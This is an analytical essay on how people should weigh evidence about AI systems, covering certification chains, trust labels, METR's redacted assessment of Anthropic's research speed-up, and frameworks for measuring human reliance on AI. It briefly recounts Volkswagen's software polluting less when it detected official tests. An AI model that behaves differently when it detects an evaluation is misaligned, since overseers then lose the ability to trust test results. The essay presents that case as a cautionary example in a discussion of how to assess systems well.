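A patient cannot re-examine 300 moles to find out how often a program misses cancer, and a clinic cannot do so before it has the program. Both depend on others who have already assessed it, such as a certifier, a reviewer or a colleague. Schlicker and colleagues call information from these people a secondary cue, because it results from someone else's assessment. A primary cue comes from the system itself, such as the result of a clinic's own test.

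Relying on secondary cues is usually sensible. Clinics that share the results of one trial, for example, do not each have to pay for their own. Most people also lack the expertise to evaluate a system's documentation, as Schlicker and colleagues note, citing the computer scientists Bran Knowles and John Richards. But a secondary cue depends on the judge as well as the system, and the reader may know little about either.

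### One program, four retellings

Suppose the developer of the melanoma program tests it on 600 sharp hospital photographs, mostly of light skin, and gets the overall figure of 90% that hides its lower accuracy on dark skin. News of this result then reaches a patient in four steps:

| Who passes it on | What they pass on | What the next person cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "90% accurate on 600 photographs" | The gap of 15 points between light and dark skin |
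| Certifier | A certificate for exceeding 85% accuracy | The actual figure, and the kind of photographs in the test |
| Hospital | An email to staff: "approved for clinical use" | That the minimum was 85%, and that the program was also the cheapest |
| Doctor | "Our approved system found nothing wrong with this mole" | How little the doctor knows about the program |

The patient has dark skin, took the photograph with her phone and would want at least 90% accuracy. For people like her the program is about 80% accurate on good photographs, and nobody has tested it on bad ones. Everyone in the chain told the truth, but information still went missing. The certifier had the best chance to recover it, but would have had to test the program instead of reading the developer's summary.

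Losses of this kind compound at each step. Suppose each person's opinion correlates at 0.8 with that of the person before, and nobody has any other source of information. After four steps, the patient's opinion correlates with the developer's at only 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If she could read the certifier's report herself, there would be two steps and the correlation would be 0.64.

Real chains are less orderly. Schlicker and colleagues describe a network in which information also travels backwards, for example when a user reports a fault and the developer corrects it. A manager may adopt a system because another team seems happy with it, and a speech by the chief executive can also be a secondary cue.

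When reviewers rely on one another, one opinion can look like several. Suppose a certificate raises the chance that a program is good from 50% to 80%. A favourable magazine review that is equally informative and independent would raise it further, to 94%. If the reviewer praised the program only because of the certificate, the chance stays at 80%. Similarly, if thousands of people review a chatbot without ever learning whether its answers were right, their ratings mostly show whether they enjoyed using it.

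### Deception, error, omission and different standards

Some secondary cues are deliberately false. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official tests than on the road. Regulators passed on the false results in good faith. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

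Honest people can also misjudge a system. A doctor who has used the melanoma program on 20 easy cases may sincerely recommend it to a colleague, and threatening her with penalties would not make her better informed. The colleague would do better to ask how many cases she has used it on and whether she found out which of its answers were right.

A cue can also mislead by omission, as the developer's overall figure did. People leave things out to be brief, or because privacy rules or trade secrets prevent them from saying more. Omissions are hard to detect because a report with an important gap can look complete.

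Finally, the judge may have applied a standard that the reader does not share. A hospital's managers might call a system trustworthy because it reduces costs, and a doctor might take them to mean that it is accurate. Similarly, WebTrust, a 1990s seal for online shops, covered business practices and security, but a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor found that it raised shoppers' expectations of the products. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a warning for AI seals. Certifiers can address the problem by printing what they checked on the seal, though shoppers may not read it.

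### Experiments with labels

Labels can change opinions. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Four had no label, and the other twelve had a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants had read that the colours showed how well a product met the seven criteria of the European Commission's expert group. Their trust, acceptance of the product and intention to use it all rose from red to yellow to green, and they would pay more for a product with a better colour. Advertising slogans made no difference.

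The results for trust were about 7 × 10²³¹ times more probable if the labels had an effect than if they had none. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. The design also made an effect likely, because people rated one product after another with little besides the label to show which were better.

Pfeuffer also assigned the colours at random, without using thresholds, so the products had no actual trustworthiness to compare people's judgements with. The experiment shows that labels influence people but not that they make people's judgements more accurate, and a false green label would presumably have had the same effect as an accurate one.

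The format of a label matters too. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, tested labels for privacy and data security on 102 people. Written labels produced more trust than coloured ones that conveyed the same information, but people were willing to pay more for products with coloured labels.

In both experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with an intermediate label. Pfeuffer sees this as an unjustified bias and a reason to make labels compulsory. Whether it is a mistake depends on why the label is missing. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs are good, and that a certifier passes 90% of good programs and 10% of bad ones. If developers submit every program, 50 end up without a certificate, and only five of those are good. If they submit only a fifth of the good programs and a fifth of the bad ones, 90 have no certificate, and 41 of those are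 good. In the second case a missing certificate is almost uninformative, and an intermediate rating is about right. Compulsory labels would make a missing label informative, which is a different reason to require them.

Tausch and colleagues found much weaker effects. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to give to a financial adviser. One group had a human adviser, and the other three had a robo-advisor, a program that invests money for its users. Of these three groups, one learned nothing about the program's quality, one read that it had been certified by TÜV, a German testing organization best known for car inspections, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly.

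| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Program, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Program, proved correct | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Tausch and colleagues' data do not support their title's suggestion that the proof was "decisive for investment behavior". Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three programs (p = 0.54 for the investments). The medians differed by €15,000, but people tended to choose round numbers, which can make a median change sharply. The means of the groups with a proof and with no assurance differed by about €4,300, with a standard error of about €3,900, so the true effect could be zero or as large as €12,000.

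The seals had a clear effect only on how well people felt they understood the program. People whose program came with a proof rated their understanding at 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for people who had no information about the program's quality. They had read only a few sentences about the proof, so some of the added understanding may have been illusory.

Participants then learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year over five years or lost 3% a year, and read that market conditions were partly responsible. They still rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. A single result that was partly due to luck affected their opinions far more than a mathematical guarantee did.

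Several differences could explain why Pfeuffer's labels worked and these seals did not. Her participants saw red, yellow and green products in turn and could compare them, while each participant in Tausch and colleagues' study saw only one adviser. None of the seals was a negative rating. The descriptions also contained disclaimers, including one that certification did not ensure that the program worked correctly. If participants took that seriously, ignoring the certificate was reasonable. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the details.

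Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy or only reliable. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy tested whether the choice of label affects people's judgements by having 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The two groups gave similar answers about three driving scenarios, including how much the AI was to blame (3.50 and 3.52), and their overall acceptance of the technology did not differ significantly.

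Two of eight further questions did show a difference. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). With eight questions, one result just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The result about caring is stronger, but Dorsch and Deroy point out that their text on trustworthy AI said it "should care about ethical norms", which may have influenced the answers. They had no group without a label, so the experiment shows that the two words have similar effects but can't show whether labels have any effect at all.

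### Who judges the judge?

A clinic that relies on a certificate has to decide whether the certifier is any good. It could check whether another organization has accredited the certifier, but then it would have to judge that organization too, and so on in what philosophers call an infinite regress.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the certifier. Let q be the chance that it does its job properly, passing 90% of good programs and 10% of bad ones. Otherwise it passes everything. If half of all programs are good, the chance that a program with a certificate is good is:

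(1 − 0.1q) / (2 − q)

The chance that the program is good is 90% if the clinic is sure that the certifier is careful (q = 1), 77% if q is 0.8 and 63% if q is 0.5. Suppose that q is 0.8 and an auditor inspects the certifier. The auditor would expose a careless certifier three times out of four and would never wrongly accuse a careful one. If the auditor finds no fault, q rises to 0.94 and the chance that the program is good rises to 86%. Checking the auditor as well could add at most four points, so a clinic can stop after a few steps without losing much.

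A sceptic can answer that the clinic's only evidence for the auditor's success rate is someone's claim. The calculation shows that more checking soon stops being worthwhile, but not where the clinic's initial confidence should come from.

Knowles and Richards argued in 2021 that the public does not need to understand the documentation of AI systems, only to know that experts examine it on the public's behalf and that an authority can punish those who break the rules. A certifier that would lose its licence for approving a dangerous system has a reason to be careful, even if it is not conscientious. But incentives can also make certifiers lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. AI developers who choose and pay their own certifiers could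 create the same problem.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill puts more weight on evidence that people can check. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, she argued that to place their trust well, people need both information and a way to judge it. She wanted institutions to account for their work to independent people able to assess it, and criticized systems of targets that distort the work they measure. But she thought accountability could not remove the need for trust. She said a longer chain of guarantees is no better unless it ends with a source that people trust, and she saw no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians.

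Checkable evidence still helps, because the clinic no longer depends on one chain. If a certifier publishes its test photographs and results, a rival developer, a university or a journalist can look for mistakes. The clinic does not need to check anything itself if it has reason to believe that somebody with a motive to find errors has tried. Many separate people would then have to fail at once, though this does not refute the sceptic, since all of them could be wrong or corrupt. Outsiders cannot make these checks when the evidence has to stay secret.

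### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Outsiders can hardly judge this because most of the evidence is inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had more than eleven weeks of access, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

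METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". AP's opening summary did not mention the uncertainty or that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and it changed the period of comparison. A reader could easily conclude that all of Anthropic's work had doubled in speed.

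Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

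Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Because the remaining evidence supports such a wide range, readers must partly take METR's word for why it settled on about two.

There are good reasons to think METR reported its real opinion. In May, METR (2026) had said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

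METR's access also revealed an omission. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

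An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its data still has a motive not to offend the company. Terms of access also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Such disclosures let readers see which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot inspect.

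Readers need the hidden evidence most for detecting honest mistakes. METR's record of public disagreement is a reason to believe it is sincere, but a sincere evaluator can misread data, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Only someone else who saw that evidence could tell whether METR interpreted it correctly.

A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for METR's full, unredacted report, and Anthropic refused. The company's head of UK and Ireland accepts in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it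 to Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

If Anthropic agrees, a second body with different interests will read the evidence, though the public will still not see it. How much this adds depends on how the committee reviews the report, which contains the evidence METR selected and METR's interpretation of it. Members who only follow METR's reasoning could repeat its mistakes, but experts who analysed Anthropic's data themselves might find them.

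## From perception to decision

Suppose a doctor knows from the evidence exactly how accurate the melanoma program is. She still has to decide what to do when its result for a particular mole differs from her diagnosis.

To see how far her knowledge of its accuracy helps, suppose that she and the program each classify the same 100 moles as cancerous or harmless:

| | Moles | Doctor right | Program right |
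|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| They disagree | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

When she and the program agree, she has no choice to make, so she gets 60 of those 70 cases right whatever she thinks of the program. If she follows it in all 30 disagreements, she gets another 20 right, for a total of 80.

She might reason instead that the program is right in two thirds of disagreements, so she should follow it in two thirds of them. If she picks them at random, her expected score falls to about 77:

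60 + 30 × (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 76.7

Each time she overrules the program at random, her chance of being right falls from two-thirds to one-third. If she knows only how accurate she and the program are overall, she should always follow the program, and even perfectly precise overall figures can't raise her score above 80. She would score 90 if she chose correctly in every disagreement, but to get closer to that, she needs information about the individual case.

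The quality of the photograph might provide it. Suppose that 10 of the 30 disagreements involve blurred photographs and she is right about 8 of those, while the program is right about 18 of the 20 moles in sharp photographs. If she follows the program only when the photograph is sharp, she gets 26 disagreements right and scores 86. She still follows the program in two thirds of disagreements, but scores nine points more than when she picked them at random.

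### A standard for judging decisions

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition asks people to know things they may have no way of knowing. The definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The doctor who picks at random gets 77 cases right, more than she would alone (70) but fewer than the program (80), which suggests that she relies on it too little. By the usual definition, however, her main fault is relying on it too much, because she accepts a wrong answer about 17 times, including the 10 cases in which both she and the program were wrong, and rejects a right one only about 7 times.

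Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker would follow the AI, which is two thirds for the 100 moles.

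The framework then uses five scores:

- **R₀** is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. Here it is 80.
- **R** is the ideal decision-maker's score, here 86.
- **Δ = R − R₀** is the value of combining the person and the AI, here 6.
- **B** is the real person's score.
- **Rₘ** is the best score anyone could get with the real person's level of reliance.

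The gap between R and B has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A loss of 1 is as large as the whole value of combining the two. Three ways of using the melanoma program would give these results:

| How the doctor treats disagreements | Reliance level | B | Rₘ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
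|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follows it in two thirds, at random | 67% | 76.7 | 86 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Follows it in half, at random | 50% | 75 | 82 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The doctor who follows the program in a random two thirds of disagreements has exactly the appropriate level of reliance, yet she does worse than the doctor who always follows it. Advice to trust the program more or less would not address her problem, which is that she does not know which photographs it handles badly. The zero in the top row needs careful reading, because a doctor who always follows the program may be just as bad at telling cases apart. The measure cannot detect this, since she never tries to tell them apart.

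Losses are measured in points scored, so a departure from the appropriate level of reliance counts only if it lowers the score. If a doctor and a program were both guessing, any level of reliance would do equally well.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from law school admissions tests with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong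 questions, so making people generally more sceptical would have addressed only the smaller problem.

In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also having people's answers. Such an experiment can show that people fail to follow a superior AI, but it is a poor test of whether they can combine the AI's information with their own.

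In the last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Committing to an answer first may therefore help people follow an AI about as often as they should without helping them judge when to follow it.

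These figures depend on a difficult estimate, because every hotel review is different and researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the ideal decision-maker as if it recognized each case and knew the outcome. For the 100 moles, that would set R at 90 instead of 86 and count unavoidable errors against the doctor. Guo and colleagues also ran a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions. The result for hotel reviews is the safest, because people's answers added little even for a decision-maker that knew more than anyone could.

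### Information the person does not already have

Later work by the same group measures how much a piece of information could improve a person's decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of new information V to someone whose decisions are D as:

R(D and V) − R(D)

R is again the ideal decision-maker's expected score, first with both the person's decisions and the new information, then with her decisions alone.

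Their example is the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If it rains on 30% of days, the best policy without a forecast is to leave the umbrella at home, which loses an average of 30 points a day, compared with 35 for always carrying it. A perfect forecast would eliminate this loss, so it is worth 30 points a day to someone who has no forecast, but nothing to someone whose decisions already reflect it.

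So two equally accurate AIs can differ in how much they help. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people in the United States, who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but could make little use of two of them, which the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts, with random noise added to keep it from being too accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both were wrong by about 14% on average, but by the researchers' calculation, the AI that used all six could add more than twice as much to people's own guesses.

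Participants gained only slightly more from the AI that used all six facts, which reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. The difference grew when the display also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses. Error then fell by 6.9 points with the more informative AI and by 5.3 with the other. An ordinary explanation, showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the AI's estimate, did no better than no explanation. The researchers had built the missing knowledge into the task, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but not how often real users would benefit.

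A reanalysis of Groh and colleagues' deepfake experiment suggests that people leave much of the available information unused. More than 5,000 participants judged whether videos were genuine, with help from an AI that was right about 65% of the time. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, a figure that matches its accuracy only by coincidence. People's unaided judgements contained about 15%, and the judgements they made with the AI's help contained about 30%. Although participants saw the AI's predictions, their final judgements contained less than half as much of this value as the predictions did.

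*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that a higher benchmark score shows that an AI's answers have become more valuable on their own, but that the value of an assistant depends on what the AI and the person know together. Developers could also train AI to look for what people have missed. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to read a text and rewards them for finding useful information that the decision-makers have not used.

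### Radiologists with an AI

Experts might be better than online volunteers at combining an AI's information with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. For each condition, such as an abnormality of the heart, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored these answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

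The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Diagnoses did improve when the radiologists saw the clinical history, which the AI did not use.

A low opinion of the AI cannot easily explain this. The radiologists had read about its performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They also moved their estimates towards its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they combined the information wrongly, and describe how with this equation:

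log-odds(final estimate) = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × log-odds(own estimate)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its prediction if the patient has the condition divided by the probability of that prediction if the patient does not. An ideal radiologist would give the AI's evidence and her own opinion a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and would count only the AI evidence she did not already have. The radiologists erred by giving the AI less weight than their own opinion (b < d) and by treating its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

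Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI's evidence also favours pneumonia by 1.5 to 1, but it is based only on the same shadow. It adds nothing new, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats it as independent, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds to 2.25 to 1 and arriving at 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still make better diagnoses with it than without it. Double counting can make her diagnoses worse. In the example, underweighting limits the damage from double counting, since giving the AI half weight would take her to 65%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct the underweighting but make the double counting more harmful.

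The researchers also calculated the best way to divide the work if radiologists kept making these mistakes. Most cases would go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction, and few would go to a radiologist with AI assistance. If radiologists combined the information correctly, assistance would be the best choice for many more patients.

There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to hospitals today. First, the AI is CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, and the first version of the paper appeared in 2023. Second, accuracy was measured against the opinion of specialists who had seen the clinical history, so showing participants that history could have brought them closer to the specialists even if it did not bring them closer to the truth. A separate analysis by Guo and colleagues partly answers the second concern by using blood tests for heart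 problems as the standard. It found that radiologists' written reports and the predictions of five AI models each contained useful information that the other lacked. Combining the two therefore had value, even if the radiologists in the experiment could not obtain it.

### What happens when people and AI are combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. They express each difference as g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages:

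| People and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The AI alone, where it was the better one | −0.54 |
| People alone, where they were the better ones | +0.46 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Compared with the better of the two alone, people working with AI did worse on tasks with a fixed set of answers (−0.27) and better on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is significant.

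Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks from one experiment. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to rely on themselves.

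The framework of reliance and discrimination makes the contrast clearer. Someone who follows an AI in a random share x of disagreements will have an accuracy of:

person's accuracy + x × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

For the hotel reviews, an x of 78% gives 69%, so people could have got that result without being able to tell when the AI was right. A random mixture can't explain the result for the bird pictures, because it could never exceed 81%, so people must have known something about which answers to accept. In some conditions, the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was on that type of picture, which is the kind of information the doctor needs about blurred photographs.

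The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of today's systems existed, and the calculation changes with better systems. Suppose the doctor and a newer melanoma program agree on 70 moles and are right about 68, and the program is right in 27 of the 30 disagreements. Always following the program scores 95, and choosing correctly in every disagreement scores 98, so combining their judgments can now add at most 3 points. If the doctor still overrules the program in a random third of disagreements, she scores 87. She therefore loses 8 points by overruling it, compared with about 3 when she used the older program.

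In that situation, knowing how good the system is overall is almost enough to make good decisions. It may not be enough if the three cases that only the doctor gets right are the ones in which a mistake would kill the patient. But she would need to identify those cases reliably, and with only three in every hundred, she would have few chances to learn how.

Evidence from newer AI systems suggests that combining human and AI judgments can still be worthwhile if people don't have to do the combining themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. This does not contradict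 the meta-analysis, because the diagnosis study pooled the answers of several doctors and models, while more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis showed one person an AI's answer and let that person decide.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People also have to decide whether to use an AI for a task at all, which requires knowing how they would manage without it. METR tested whether experienced programmers know this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers chose real tasks from open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers believed that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

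These developers could see whether the AI's code worked, but not how long the task would have taken without the AI. Someone can therefore judge an AI's answers fairly well and still be wrong about whether using it helps.

The result is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why the second experiment did not produce a reliable answer. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include a small slowdown.

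More importantly, the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might have saved the most time. METR (2026) considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that the new figures understate the effect. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some developers from taking on slow work.

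People's expectations of AI now determine whether they are willing to be measured, which makes it harder to check whether those expectations are right. Surveys avoid this problem but depend on the same judgements that were wrong in 2025. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work very quick. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to her project.

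METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively thinks that knowing about the earlier result made their estimates more accurate, though it accepts that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. Seven respondents said that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the measures. METR could inspect public results from two of these respondents and was confident that both had exaggerated.

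Another way around the problem is to give everyone AI but vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design should put off fewer people because nobody has to work without AI, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

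### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing reliance

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than running experiments like these. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. If ratings predicted reliance well, researchers could skip the experiments.

One obstacle is that a questionnaire can measure several things at once. The one by Jian and colleagues, for example, covers trustworthiness, trust and familiarity. Suppose a doctor used the melanoma program for a year, found that it often missed cancers and stopped relying on it. Her familiarity with it would have risen while her trust in it fell, and a total score could hide both changes. Other questionnaires that are meant to measure trust cover only a system's abilities and good intentions, so they measure perceived trustworthiness instead.

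Researchers also alter the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite another estimate that this happens in more than half of publications. Such terms can affect how people rate a technology, but researchers rarely check whether the altered version still measures the same thing. Others write their own questions for a single study, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other studies.

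A better questionnaire would not fully solve the problem, because respondents themselves may not distinguish between the concepts. In Ventura and colleagues' study, for example, participants gave almost the same ratings for trust as for estimated accuracy.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not reliably predict behaviour, because time pressure and other circumstances also affect reliance. A doctor might rate her trust in the melanoma program at 5 out of 10 all year, but follow it in half of their disagreements in a quiet month and 90% in a busy one. Trust and behaviour can also respond to different features of a product, as they did to the written and coloured labels in Pfeuffer's privacy experiment.

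### Should researchers measure only decisions?

One response to these problems is to drop trust ratings and measure what people do. Patients benefit or suffer from a doctor's decisions, not from her attitude to the program. A decision is also right or wrong, unlike a trust rating of 5 out of 10. Guo and colleagues show how much researchers can learn from decisions alone, using a framework that needs the person's own answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the truth, but no ratings.

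But decisions alone do not show what went wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination loss can arise because people misjudge when the AI is right or when they are right themselves, and that their framework does not separate the two causes. For example, one doctor may overrule the 80% accurate melanoma program because she thinks it is only 60% accurate. Another may know its accuracy but believe that she is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Both could make the same decisions, but the first needs to see the program's test results and the second needs to see her own record. Neither would help a third doctor who makes the same decisions because her department head dislikes the program.

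Decisions also provide no information about people who have not yet used a system or have refused to try it. A hospital that wants to know why half its doctors never open the program has to ask them, because there are no disagreements between those doctors and the program to analyse.

This reply supports asking people for beliefs that researchers can check, rather than for general trust ratings. Researchers can ask "How many of the program's next 20 answers will be right?" or "What is the chance that you are right about this mole?" They can then compare the answers with the truth and with the person's decisions. Agarwal and colleagues could detect double counting because they had recorded radiologists' probabilities with and without the AI, as well as their recommendations. METR could show that developers were wrong about AI's effect on their speed because it had timed their work and asked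 for their estimates.
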